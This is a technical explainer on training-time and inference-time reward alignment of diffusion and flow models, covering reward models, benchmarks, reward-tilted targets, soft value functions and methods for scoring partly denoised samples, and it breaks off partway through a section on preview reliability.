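# Training-time and inference-time alignment of diffusion models, and the scoring of unfinished samples

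## What diffusion alignment is, and the two ways of doing it

A diffusion model generates an image, a video, a molecule or a passage of text by starting from random noise and removing it in many steps. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate a large collection of examples. Diffusion alignment then makes the model's samples score well on a chosen measure, called the reward, such as how much people like an image or how tightly a molecule binds to a protein. Training-time alignment changes the model's weights so that its ordinary samples score higher. Inference-time alignment leaves the weights unchanged and steers or selects samples while the model generates them. Rewards apply to finished samples, but most methods of both kinds also have to judge unfinished samples that are still partly noise, and much of the research is about doing this accurately and with little compute.

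### How a diffusion model generates

Training starts from clean data, to which the developers add noise. If z_0 is a clean sample and ε is an array of the same size filled with standard Gaussian noise, the mixture at noise level t is

z_t = (1 − t) z_0 + t ε.

The sample is clean at t=0 and pure noise at t=1. In between, it is called an unfinished sample, or noisy latent. Flow matching, a recent formulation of diffusion, uses these weights; older diffusion models mix signal and noise in other proportions.

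A neural network v(z_t, t) then learns to predict ε − z_0, the direction from the clean sample to the noise. The network receives z_t, the noise level t and usually a text prompt, but not z_0 or ε. Many pairs of z_0 and ε could have produced the same z_t. Since training penalises the squared error, the best prediction is the average of ε − z_0 over those pairs. This average is the velocity, the rate at which an unfinished sample changes as t grows.

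To generate a sample, the sampler draws pure noise z_1 and follows the velocity backwards, repeating the update z_{t−Δ} = z_t − Δ · v(z_t, t), where Δ is the step size, until it reaches t=0. This usually takes tens of steps, each with at least one pass through a large network. Other diffusion models predict the noise, the clean sample or the score (the gradient of the log-density of noisy samples) instead of the velocity. The appendix of *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) gives formulas for converting between these quantities, so for most purposes "diffusion" and "flow" models are one family.

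The velocity also gives a one-step guess at the finished result, the denoised estimate:

ẑ_0 = z_t − t · v(z_t, t).

If the network could output the true ε − z_0, the right-hand side would be (1 − t) z_0 + tε − tε + t z_0, which simplifies to z_0. The network instead outputs an average, so the formula returns the mean of all clean samples compatible with z_t. Researchers often call this mean the Tweedie estimate, after the formula that links it to the score.

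The denoised estimate is an average of plausible clean samples, and it may not be plausible itself. Suppose the clean data were single numbers, −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the unfinished sample were z_t = 0. Both clean values would be equally likely, so the estimate would be 0, which never occurs in the data. With images, this averaging causes blur. Near t=1, the estimate is close to the mean of all the images the model might generate for the prompt, and it sharpens as t falls. Many alignment methods still pass this estimate to a reward model, and the resulting bias is a recurring problem.

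Most image models run this process in a compressed space. An encoder turns an image into a smaller array, called the latent, the model denoises the latent, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, credit this design with making text-to-image models practical, because denoising full-size images took so much computation. It complicates alignment because reward models usually take pixels as input, so a latent must be decoded before they can score it.

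The update above solves an ordinary differential equation and is deterministic, so the same starting noise always gives the same image. A stochastic sampler instead solves a stochastic differential equation, adding fresh noise at every step and compensating with a stronger push towards clean data. With an exact model and small enough steps, both samplers produce the same distribution of samples at every noise level, which *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (2026) uses to treat flow and diffusion models together. The choice of sampler matters for alignment because a deterministic sampler is random only in its starting noise, whereas a stochastic sampler can turn one unfinished sample into many different images. The stochastic sampler therefore gives an alignment method alternatives to choose between, and gives each step a probability that reinforcement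 learning can raise or lower.

### What "alignment" means here

In AI safety, alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. The diffusion literature uses the word more narrowly. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) equates alignment with reward maximisation and takes most of its examples from protein design, where the reward may be stability or binding affinity. The reward can include harmlessness, but a model aligned in this sense is harmless only to the extent that the reward measures harm accurately.

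Pretraining does not produce such alignment because it trains a model to reproduce its training data, whatever their quality. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) points out that the training images are noisy and that their captions differ from what users type. The results it lists are wrong numbers of objects, distorted limbs, unappealing styles and toxic content. Similarly, a model that has learned to generate drug-like molecules has no particular tendency to produce ones that bind strongly to a given target.

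### The rewards and benchmarks

Most reward models for images learn from people's choices between two images made from the same prompt. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers image A to image B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)). Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts r until these probabilities fit the recorded choices.

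The table lists the scores that recur in the experiments. Accuracy is the share of image pairs in which the image people preferred gets the higher score, so guessing would give 50%. The figures for the first five scores come from the survey by Liu and colleagues, and those for HPSv3 come from *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment*, so small differences between HPSv3 and the others mean little.

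| Score | What it is | Accuracy on ImageReward's data | Accuracy on HPSv2's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | Similarity of prompt and image according to CLIP, a general image–text model | 54.3% | 71.2% |
| Aesthetic score | Small network on top of CLIP's image features | 57.4% | 72.6% |
| ImageReward | Image–text model trained on 137,000 expert comparisons | 65.1% | 70.6% |
| PickScore | CLIP retrained on over 580,000 examples from users of a web app | 62.9% | 79.8% |
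| HPSv2 | CLIP retrained on 798,000 choices by 57 hired annotators | 65.7% | 83.3% |
| HPSv3 | Vision-language model trained on 1.17 million comparisons | 67.8% | 85.5% |

The aesthetic score is computed without the prompt, as *ReNO* (2024) notes, so a generator can raise it by ignoring what the user asked for. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) introduced PickScore. On the paper's own test set, where a tie earns half a point, PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human judges and 56.8% for the aesthetic score, which matched random guessing. The judges were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the original user had in mind. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) added real photographs and images from newer generators to the training data, and its model outputs a mean and an uncertainty for each image instead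 of a single number.

None of these scores closely matches human judgement. Liu and colleagues observe that reward models tend to do best on the dataset they were trained on and that their accuracies mostly stay below 80%. They also warn against judging an aligned model by the reward used to align it, so careful experiments also report several other scores. The choice of reward can matter a good deal even when everything else stays fixed. In a user study in *HPSv3++* (2026), 12 annotators compared images from two copies of the generator Qwen-Image, trained by the same reinforcement learning but with different reward models. They preferred the copy trained with HPSv3++, a successor to HPSv3, in 77.5% of comparisons.

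*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) is a different kind of benchmark, which checks facts about the image. It has 553 template prompts, such as "a photo of three dogs", in six groups covering single objects, pairs, counts, colours, positions and the matching of colours to objects. An object detector looks for the requested objects, CLIP classifies their colours, and each image passes or fails. The final score is the average pass rate over the six groups, often written as a fraction such as 0.62. In 2023 the pass-or-fail results agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time.

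The detector has since become less reliable on newer generators. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected over 23,000 human annotations on eight models and found the automatic score too low by as much as 17.7 percentage points. Human annotators gave the best model 96.7%, which leaves almost no room to measure improvement. GenEval scored Stable Diffusion 3 Medium slightly above Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (69.8% against 69.6%), while people scored it lower (75.2% against 77.0%). In an alignment experiment, a gain of two or three points on GenEval is therefore weak evidence of improvement by itself. The replacement benchmark, GenEval 2, has 800 harder prompts, and the best of the eight models got every element right on only 35.8% of those that people checked.

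### The target distribution

If alignment meant only maximising reward, the ideal model would produce the single top-scoring image every time. Because reward models are imperfect, that image may well be an abnormal one that scores highly because of the reward model's mistakes. Optimising too strongly for reward can raise the score while reducing quality and diversity, as *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) notes of fine-tuned models. This is called reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking. The standard remedy is to seek high reward while staying close to the pretrained model.

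Let p(x) be the pretrained model's distribution over finished samples for a given prompt, and q(x) the distribution of the aligned model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q ‖ p), is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over samples from q. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The objective is to choose q so as to maximise

E_q[r(x)] − α KL(q ‖ p),

where E_q is the average over samples from q and the positive number α sets the price of departing from the pretrained model. The solution is the reward-tilted distribution

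p*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/α) / C,

in which C is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, write both terms of the objective as one average and substitute the definition of p*:

E_q[r(x)] − α KL(q ‖ p) = α E_q[log(p(x) exp(r(x)/α) / q(x))] = α log C − α KL(q ‖ p*).

The term α log C does not depend on q, and the last divergence is smallest, at zero, when q = p*.

To see what α does, suppose a model draws a plain image with probability 0.9 and a good one with probability 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the good image's weight grows by a factor of e², about 7.4, and its probability rises to 45%. With α = 0.1, its probability rises to 99.96%. If the pretrained model gives an image zero probability, that probability stays zero at any α, so tilting can only redistribute probability among images the model could already produce.

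The right α depends on the units of the reward, which vary widely. In *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment*, ordinary samples from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium average about 0.95 on ImageReward, 5.3 on the aesthetic score, 0.28 on HPSv2 and 22.6 on PickScore. Adding a constant to a reward changes nothing, because C absorbs it. This is convenient because preference data determine only the differences between rewards.

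### Two routes to the target

Training-time methods treat q as the output distribution of a model and adjust the model's weights to bring q closer to the optimum, p*. If training succeeded completely, ordinary sampling from the new model would draw from p*. Inference-time methods keep p and change the sampling procedure so that the results follow p*, or at least come closer to it. Doing this exactly requires knowing, at each step, how much reward an unfinished sample can be expected to lead to, which is called its value. In practice, some fine-tuning methods depart from this theory by leaving out the KL term, and some samplers do so by simply maximizing the score.

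| | What it changes | When it pays its cost | What it needs from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-time alignment | The model's weights | Once before use, and again for every new reward or base model | Scores for reinforcement learning, gradients for backpropagation; methods that learn from preference pairs need no reward model |
| Inference-time alignment | The starting noise, the denoising steps or the choice among candidates | With every sample | Scores for selection, gradients for guidance |

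The need for gradients is most limiting outside image generation, because most image rewards are neural networks, which are differentiable. Uehara and colleagues point out that many useful rewards in molecular design are physics simulations, which return a number but no gradient.

*Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning as tying each reward to one checkpoint, so a new version of the model needs a new training run. *MIRA* (2025) notes that inference-time methods require compute for each image, in an amount that varies with the sampler. In *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment*, four existing fine-tuning methods took between 122 and 192 GPU-hours on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and one established form of gradient guidance took about 53 seconds per image on the same model. Ignoring the ordinary compute for sampling and any difference in quality or hardware,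 a training run therefore takes about as much GPU time as guiding ten thousand images. A public image service quickly passes that number, but a laboratory looking for a few hundred candidate proteins may never reach it.

The simplest inference-time method is best-of-N: generate N finished samples, score each one and keep the highest. It works with any reward, needs no gradients and does not require scoring unfinished samples. When Kirstain and colleagues varied the starting noise and the prompt wording and used PickScore to choose among the resulting images, human raters preferred the chosen image to the model's ordinary output 71.4% of the time.

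The weakness of best-of-N is how much computation it needs. Xu and colleagues picked the best of 64 images in some of their demonstrations, and they called generating and then filtering expensive and inefficient. At 40 denoising steps per image, choosing one picture from 64 candidates takes 2,560 steps. If only one sample in a hundred satisfies the prompt, then more than half the time none of the 64 candidates will satisfy it. Best-of-N also runs every poor candidate through all 40 steps, because it has no way to recognise one earlier.

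## The value of an unfinished sample

In the best-of-64 example, if a sampler could identify the weaker half of the candidates after 10 of their 40 steps, dropping them would save 960 of the 2,560 steps. Other methods depend even more on early judgement. Guidance has to push a sample towards higher reward while it is still mostly noise, and reinforcement learning has to determine which of the 40 steps led to a good image. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (Jain, Sareen and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as the credit-assignment problem of reinforcement learning, in which a player learns only at the end of a game whether the moves were good.

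The value of an unfinished sample, which all these methods need, has two common definitions.

### Plain and soft value

Let p(z_0 | z_t) be the distribution of the clean samples compatible with an unfinished sample z_t. It favours clean samples that the pretrained model generates often and that noise could easily have turned into z_t. The value function is the average reward over this distribution:

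U_t(z_t) = E[r(z_0) | z_t].

The soft value function averages the exponentiated reward and then takes the logarithm:

V_t(z_t) = α log E[exp(r(z_0)/α) | z_t].

At t=0 both equal the reward. At t=1 the sample is pure noise and carries no information about the clean sample, so every z_1 has the same value. The soft value at t=1 is α log C, where C is the constant in the reward-tilted distribution.

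The exponential gives extra weight to high rewards, so the soft value is higher when the outcome is uncertain. A state that will certainly earn a reward of 1 and a state that will earn 2 or 0 with equal probability both have a plain value of 1. The uncertain state has a soft value of 1.43 with α = 1 and 1.93 with α = 0.1. The soft value approaches the best reward still reachable as α shrinks, and the plain value as α grows.

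This optimism makes sense if steering will continue. The previous section showed that α log C is the highest achievable value of E_q[r] − α KL(q ‖ p). Repeating that calculation from z_t, with p(z_0 | z_t) in place of p, gives V_t(z_t). The soft value is the highest expected reward, minus the penalty for departing from the pretrained model, that a steered sampler can still achieve from z_t. The plain value is the expected reward if ordinary denoising finishes the sample.

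In a simple special case, the reward is the log-probability that a finished image belongs to class y, and α = 1. Then exp(V_t) is the probability that the unfinished image will belong to class y once finished. Uehara and colleagues point out that this matches classifier guidance, an early method of steering diffusion models towards a chosen class. Statisticians call soft values twisting potentials, and *Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform* (2026) uses Doob's h-function, which for this target is exp(V_t/α) up to a constant factor.

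### The target at every noise level

The reward-tilted distribution p* describes finished samples, but a sampler also needs a target for the unfinished ones. To find it, take clean samples from p* and add noise to them in the usual way. Let p_t be the pretrained distribution of unfinished samples at level t, and p*_t the corresponding tilted one. Averaging over clean samples gives

p*_t(z_t) = ∫ p(z_t | z_0) p*(z_0) dz_0 = (1/C) ∫ p(z_t | z_0) p(z_0) exp(r(z_0)/α) dz_0.

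By Bayes' rule, p(z_t | z_0) p(z_0) equals p_t(z_t) p(z_0 | z_t). The factor p_t(z_t) does not depend on z_0, so it moves outside the integral:

p*_t(z_t) = (p_t(z_t)/C) ∫ p(z_0 | z_t) exp(r(z_0)/α) dz_0.

The remaining integral is the expectation in the definition of the soft value, so

p*_t(z_t) = p_t(z_t) exp(V_t(z_t)/α) / C.

This has the same form as the target for finished samples, with the soft value in place of the reward. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient removes C and leaves

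∇ log p*_t(z_t) = ∇ log p_t(z_t) + ∇V_t(z_t)/α.

The score of the aligned model is thus the pretrained score plus the gradient of V_t/α. The score determines the velocity, so the ideal velocity is v − (t/(1 − t)) ∇V_t/α. The sampler subtracts the velocity at each step, so the extra term moves the sample towards higher value. With an exact V_t and small enough steps, even a deterministic sampler would then draw from p*.

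### The ideal denoising step

A stochastic sampler moves from z_t to a less noisy state z_s with probability p(z_s | z_t). The average over everything that can follow z_t is the average, over the possible next states, of what can follow each of them. Hence

exp(V_t(z_t)/α) = E[exp(V_s(z_s)/α) | z_t].

This is the soft Bellman equation, which links the values at neighbouring noise levels, starting from the reward at t=0. The ideal denoising step is

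p*(z_s | z_t) = p(z_s | z_t) exp(V_s(z_s)/α) / exp(V_t(z_t)/α).

The new step is the pretrained step with extra weight on valuable next states, and the soft Bellman equation ensures that the new probabilities sum to one. When the steps of a whole run are multiplied together, every intermediate value appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. The remaining weight is exp((r(z_0) − V_1(z_1))/α), which equals exp(r(z_0)/α)/C because V_1 is α log C. The finished samples therefore follow p*.

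The last substitution assumes that the starting noise does not influence the finished sample. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, state this condition and satisfy it with a sampler that adds fresh noise of strength √(2t/(1 − t)). A sampler that adds less noise would also have to reweight its starting noise. The noise need not be Gaussian for the argument to hold. *D-DOIT* (2026) proves the equivalent result for masked diffusion, in which a model generates a sequence by filling in hidden tokens.

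In January 2025, a review by Uehara and colleagues unified existing inference-time methods by describing guidance, resampling and value-based search as different approximations to the ideal step. The methods must approximate it because nobody knows V_t exactly and a sampler cannot evaluate every possible next state. Gradient methods replace the ideal step with a Gaussian whose mean is the pretrained step's mean shifted by σ²∇V_t/α, where σ² is the pretrained step's variance. Selection methods draw a few candidates from the pretrained step and weight them. The review credits equivalent mathematical results to earlier work in reinforcement learning, language modelling and computational statistics.

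Fine-tuning can target the same ideal step, because that step also maximises the expected reward minus α times the total KL divergence between the aligned and pretrained steps. This is a standard objective for fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites more than a dozen fine-tuning methods as ways of fitting a model's score to the pretrained score plus an estimate of ∇V_t/α. In this analysis, the methods differ mainly in how they estimate that gradient, and many use the rewards of finished samples instead of computing a value explicitly. However, DiffusionNFT, which trains on noised copies of its own finished samples, does not reduce exactly to this form.

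### An example with two outcomes

A one-dimensional example lets us calculate every value exactly. Let the clean data again be +1 or −1 with equal probability, now with rewards of 2 and 0, and let α = 1. The tilted target then gives +1 a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88. Dandapanthula and Boffi analyse a similar case, with two equal bell curves in place of the two points, and obtain the same share for the same difference in reward.

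An unfinished sample z at noise level t has a chance σ(2(1 − t)z/t²) of ending at +1, where σ is the logistic function. This formula comes from comparing how likely each clean value was to produce z. At t = 0.8 and z = 0.8, the chance is σ(0.5), or 0.62, so the soft value is log(0.62 · e² + 0.38), or about 1.60. The table compares this state with others. Its last column gives the chance of ending at +1 if ideal steps finish the sample instead of pretrained ones.

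| State | Chance of +1, pretrained steps | Plain value | Soft value | Chance of +1, ideal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1, any z | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 0.88 |
| t = 0.8, z = 0.8 | 0.62 | 1.24 | 1.60 | 0.92 |
| t = 0.8, z = −0.8 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 1.23 | 0.82 |
| t = 0.2, z = 0.8 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| t = 0.2, z = −0.8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At t = 0.8 the two states have similar soft values because ideal steps could still bring either one to +1, and would do so 82% of the time from z = −0.8. At t = 0.2 the outcome is practically fixed. A state at z = −0.8 then has about a one in 10¹⁴ chance of ending at +1, so a sampler can discard it but cannot realistically steer it to +1.

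### Three uses of the same function

**Steering.** The gradient of the value indicates which way to push a sample. Kim (2026), in *VaLoP*, expresses the gradient of the plain value as a covariance:

∇U_t(z_t) = ((1 − t)/t²) Cov[z_0, r(z_0) | z_t].

The gradient therefore points towards compatible clean samples with above-average rewards. Kim also shows that steering shifts the denoised estimate by (t²/(1 − t)) ∇V_t/α. In the two-outcome example, the pretrained denoised estimate at z = 0 and t = 0.8 is 0. The gradient of V_t there is 0.238, and multiplying it by 0.64/0.2 gives a shift of 0.76. The steered estimate then equals the mean of the tilted target, 0.88 − 0.12, as it should, because z = 0 gives no evidence for either outcome.

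When the pretrained step moves a particle from z_t to z_s, the particle's weight is exp((V_s(z_s) − V_t(z_t))/α), as Uehara and colleagues show. Candidates from the same parent share V_t(z_t), so their relative weights depend only on V_s(z_s). For siblings at z = 0.8 and z = −0.8, the weight ratio is 1.46 at t = 0.8 and 7.4 at t = 0.2. A sampler that copies particles in proportion to their weights would give the better state 59% of the copies at the higher noise level and 88% at the lower one.

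**Assigning credit.** The difference V_s(z_s) − V_t(z_t) measures how much a step from t to s improved a sample's prospects. Suppose a run reaches z = −0.8 at t = 0.8, recovers to z = 0.8 by t = 0.2, and ends at +1. Its soft value starts at 1.43, falls to 1.23 at t = 0.8, and ends at 2. The early steps receive a credit of −0.21 and the later ones +0.77, which add up to the final reward minus the starting value. *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* (Ou, Si and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with spreading the final reward evenly over the steps, which would reward the early mistake too. However, using differences helps only if the intermediate values are reliable, and an even split doesn't need those values.

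### When the plain value is enough

The plain value is often easier to work with than the soft value. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* trains its scorer to predict the plain value because training was more stable. A network trained with squared error to predict the reward of clean samples from their noisy versions learns the average reward, which is the plain value.

By Jensen's inequality, the soft value is never below the plain one, and the two are equal only if every compatible clean sample has the same reward. The same paper derives the size of the gap when the reward is small in comparison with α. In the notation used here,

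V_t(z_t) ≈ U_t(z_t) + Var[r(z_0) | z_t]/(2α).

The gap closes at low noise, where few outcomes remain possible, and when α is large or the rewards are small. Adding the same amount to every value changes neither the gradient nor the ranking of candidates. The approximation is therefore a problem mainly when the variance differs between states, or when α is too small for the formula to hold.

The second problem can be severe. In the two-outcome example, the states z = 0.8 and z = −0.8 have equal variance at t = 0.8. With α = 1, replacing soft values with plain ones raises their weight ratio from 1.46 to 1.63. With α = 0.1, the correct ratio is 1.65, but plain values give 134. The exact sampler keeps both states because its later steps will bring nearly all samples from either one to +1. A sampler that uses plain values would almost always discard one of the states on weak evidence. Plain values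 also distort steering. With α = 1, the plain gradient moves the denoised estimate at z = 0.8 to 1.18, beyond either clean value, while the soft gradient moves it to 0.85. Kim notes that in practice users tune guidance strength for each reward, which can hide some of this error.

The plain value is still the right criterion for choosing one candidate to finish with ordinary denoising. The soft value doesn't suit this choice because it is based on alignment continuing until the end.

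### Why early judgements are uncertain

The values in the two-outcome example are exact, but at t = 0.8 they predict the result poorly. If ordinary stochastic denoising finished both states independently, the one at z = 0.8 would receive a higher reward than the other 39% of the time, a lower reward 14% of the time, and the same reward 47% of the time. Choosing between them in proportion to their exact weights and then denoising normally would raise the share of +1 from 0.50 to only 0.52. Always keeping the better state would raise it to 0.62. A better scorer could not change these figures, because z_t does not contain the missing information. Reaching 0.88 requires further steering or selection at lower noise.

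This uncertainty depends on the sampler. A deterministic sampler would take every positive z in the example to +1, so z = 0.8 would have only one possible outcome. But with a real image model, finding that outcome generally requires running the remaining steps.

Estimation errors add to this unavoidable uncertainty. *Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) still describes value estimation at high noise as a central difficulty. This matters because the coarse structure of a sample also takes shape at high noise, as Kim observes, and there may be little left to steer by the time the value estimates are reliable.

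An unfinished image can be easier to judge than a single noisy number. Suppose the same +1 or −1 appeared in 100 entries of a latent, each with independent noise. At t = 0.8, the average log-odds in favour of the correct answer would be 12.5, up from 0.125 for one entry, so the answer would usually be almost certain. Large features, such as a picture's layout, also spread over many entries, while a small detail may affect only a few.

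An experiment in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) is consistent with this. The researchers added noise to pairs of images, ten times per pair, and had a reward model choose the better image each time. The scores varied much more at high noise, but the choices were mostly stable, with an instability of only 0.063 at t = 0.8. Stability does not prove the choices were correct, and the test used noised versions of finished images, whose outcome was already settled. *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training* (2026) instead has its reward model predict an uncertainty along with each score. One part of this uncertainty grows with the noise level, to reflect the average loss of information about preferences, and another varies between samples at the same level.

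## Scoring an unfinished sample without training a scorer

The simplest way to score an unfinished sample is to estimate the finished sample and score that. A sampler can score the diffusion model's one-step prediction, complete the sample several times at random and average the rewards, or complete it once with a fast, deterministic method. All three approaches use an existing reward model unchanged, but they fail in different ways.

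### Scoring the denoised estimate

The sampler already computes the velocity at z_t for its next step, and the denoised estimate ẑ_0 follows from it by one subtraction. A decoder turns the estimate into an image, called a preview here, and the reward model scores it. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (Guimarães and Perona, 2026) uses previews to drop weak candidates partway through sampling. With the same number of denoising steps as best-of-4, scoring previews at two points raised the running time from 2.65 to 2.99 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and from 36.0 to 37.6 seconds on the larger Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Scoring takes a larger share of the running time when the generator needs only a few steps or the reward model is a large vision-language model.

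Computing the velocity at a state adds no extra work only if the sampler continues from that state. A method that proposes several next states and keeps one makes an extra full denoiser call for every proposal it rejects.

A preview's main weakness is that it shows an average of the possible outcomes. If the reward in the two-outcome example is x², the clean values +1 and −1 both score 1, so every unfinished sample has a value of exactly 1. At t = 0.8 and z = 0.8, however, the chances of the two outcomes are 0.62 and 0.38, and the denoised estimate is 0.245, which scores 0.06.

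This error is the Jensen gap, the difference between the average reward and the reward of the average. Expanding the reward around ẑ_0 to second order gives its approximate size:

E[r(z_0) | z_t] − r(ẑ_0) ≈ ½ tr(H · Cov[z_0 | z_t]),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the reward at ẑ_0 and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The first-order term vanishes because deviations from an average cancel out. For x² the formula is exact and gives the variance, 0.94. A linear reward has no gap, which is why a preview would have worked for the rewards of 2 and 0 in the previous section: they lie on the line 1 + x, and 1 + 0.245 is the plain value. If the reward curves downwards, the preview scores too high. With a reward of 1 − x², both real outcomes earn 0 and the preview earns 0.94.

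The gap depends on how uncertain the outcome is, so it varies between candidates and can change their ranking. Under the reward x², the states z = 0 and z = 1.6 at t = 0.8 are equally good, yet their previews score 0 and 0.21. A sampler that used these scores would pick z = 1.6 only because its outcome is less uncertain. The scores also rise during a run, even though no step has improved anything. By t = 0.2, a preview at z = 0.8 scores 1.00. Methods that need the soft value face a further error, because a single score doesn't measure the spread of possible rewards.

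### Blurry previews and reward models

The reward model was trained on finished images, so its scores for blurry ones are unreliable. This error is separate from the Jensen gap, which would exist even if the model rated blurry images perfectly. Yu, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Test-Time Scaling for Generative Flow Matching Models* that ordinary reward models overrate previews with strong edges, which tend to be simple and "cartoonish". A softer preview may get a low score even though the remaining steps would fill it with detail.

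*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also describes one-step predictions as often inaccurate at high noise. Its training method adds known noise to a clean image and then reconstructs the image, but a sampler making a new image has no clean original to start from.

For discrete data such as molecules or text, the estimate is a set of probabilities for each position, but the reward model is designed for definite symbols. The method in *Categorical Flow Maps* (2026) can either pass the probabilities to the reward model or round them first, and rounding gave stronger guidance. For reasoning in text, *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards* (2025) reports that models built to grade partial solutions are unreliable on half-denoised text, whose finished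 parts are scattered instead of running from the beginning.

### Averaging random rollouts

Monte Carlo rollouts avoid blur by finishing the sample. Starting from z_t, a stochastic sampler runs the remaining steps N times with fresh noise, and the reward model scores all N results. Their mean estimates the plain value. The corresponding estimate of the soft value is

α log[(1/N) Σ exp(r_i/α)],

where r_i is the reward of rollout i.

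With 32 of 40 steps left, four rollouts take 128 denoiser calls, more than it takes to generate three complete images. Running four rollouts after every step of the run would take 3,120 calls, compared with 40 for the run itself.

Four rollouts are also too few to rank states reliably. With the rewards of 2 and 0, the states z = 0.8 and z = −0.8 at t = 0.8 have plain values of 1.24 and 0.76. Four rollouts from each state rank the two correctly 65% of the time, incorrectly 14% of the time, and as tied the rest of the time. Ranking them correctly 95% of the time takes about 25 rollouts per state.

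Estimates of the soft value can fail more abruptly. With α = 0.1, the soft value at z = −0.8 is 1.90, because a good outcome still has a reasonable chance. But 15% of the time all four rollouts end at −1 and the estimate is 0; otherwise it lies between 1.86 and 2. Jensen's inequality, this time applied to the logarithm, implies that the estimate is too low on average.

This problem is much worse when success is rare. If a good outcome has probability p, the relative error in estimating p from N samples is about 1/√(Np), as Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*. Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-thousand outcome with a relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100,000 samples. This makes rollouts least useful when the pretrained model seldom produces what the user wants, which is also when alignment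 could help most.

The average is unbiased only if the stochastic sampler reproduces the model's distribution. Stochastic samplers for flow models often don't do this at practical step counts. On FLUX.1-dev, Yu and colleagues found that stochastic sampling with 105 steps still gave lower rewards than deterministic sampling with 35. Rollouts from such a sampler would underestimate the rewards that deterministic sampling could reach.

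Some variants need less computation. A run that will finish anyway supplies one rollout for every state along its path. *TDM-R1* (2026) points out that using the run's final reward for all of these states amounts to a single-sample estimate of their values. *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards* adds one extra rollout from an intermediate state and compares the outcomes to judge the steps in between. *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (2026) shortens the rollouts to a few steps and weights them by a softmax of their rewards, so that the best outcomes count most, as the soft value requires.

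*Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models* (2026) reuses one pool of samples for every state. It generates the pool quickly from pure noise and scores it once. The noising formula then gives p(z_t | x_i) for each finished sample x_i. By Bayes' rule, weighting each sample in proportion to p(z_t | x_i) and averaging over the pool estimates an expectation over the clean samples compatible with z_t, with no further network calls. In the two-outcome example, a pool with equal numbers of +1 and −1 would give the exact answer. But when the latent is large, almost all the weight can fall on the nearest sample, and the estimate then depends almost entirely on that sample's reward, even if it is a poor match.

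### Finishing the sample in a few steps

A deterministic sampler gives each unfinished sample exactly one finished image. *DenseGRPO* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the reward of this image as the reward of the unfinished sample. It runs n deterministic steps from z_t to t = 0, then decodes and scores the result. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) does the same with n = 5. Setting n = 1 gives the ordinary denoised estimate.

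Taking a few steps instead of one makes a large difference in the example with reward x². From z = 0.8 at t = 0.8, one step gives 0.245, which scores 0.06. Two equal steps give 0.96, which scores 0.92, and five give 1.00, which scores 1.00. More steps help because the last step always lands on the denoised estimate of the state before it, and with five steps that state is at t = 0.16, where little uncertainty remains. For images, the result is usually sharper and looks more like the reward model's training data.

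The sampler can reuse the first of the five velocities, so each score takes four extra denoiser calls. Scoring every state of a run this way raises the total number of calls about fivefold, although the lookaheads can run in parallel. *Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025) replaces the short run with a flow map, a network that learns to jump directly to the end of the deterministic path. Each lookahead then takes little compute, but someone first has to train the map.

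Deterministic lookahead removes the variance by ignoring the other possible outcomes. With a reward of 2 at +1 and 0 at −1, states at z = 0.01 and z = −0.01 both have a plain value of about 1.00, but exact deterministic denoising sends the first to +1 and the second to −1, so they score 2 and 0. These scores are correct if the sampler is deterministic from that point on, but they greatly exaggerate the difference between the two states if it keeps adding noise.

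### How well early scores predict the result

Yu and colleagues measured how reliable previews are on FLUX.1-dev, generating 20 images for each of 100 prompts with 35 deterministic steps per image. They ranked the previews and the finished images using reward models not adapted to noise, then compared the two rankings. Kendall's τ measures their agreement, from −1 if one reverses the other to 1 if they are identical. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2. Recall is the chance that a cut keeps the image that ends up ranked first, averaged over cuts that keep between 10% and 90% of the candidates. Random scores would give a recall of about 0.5.

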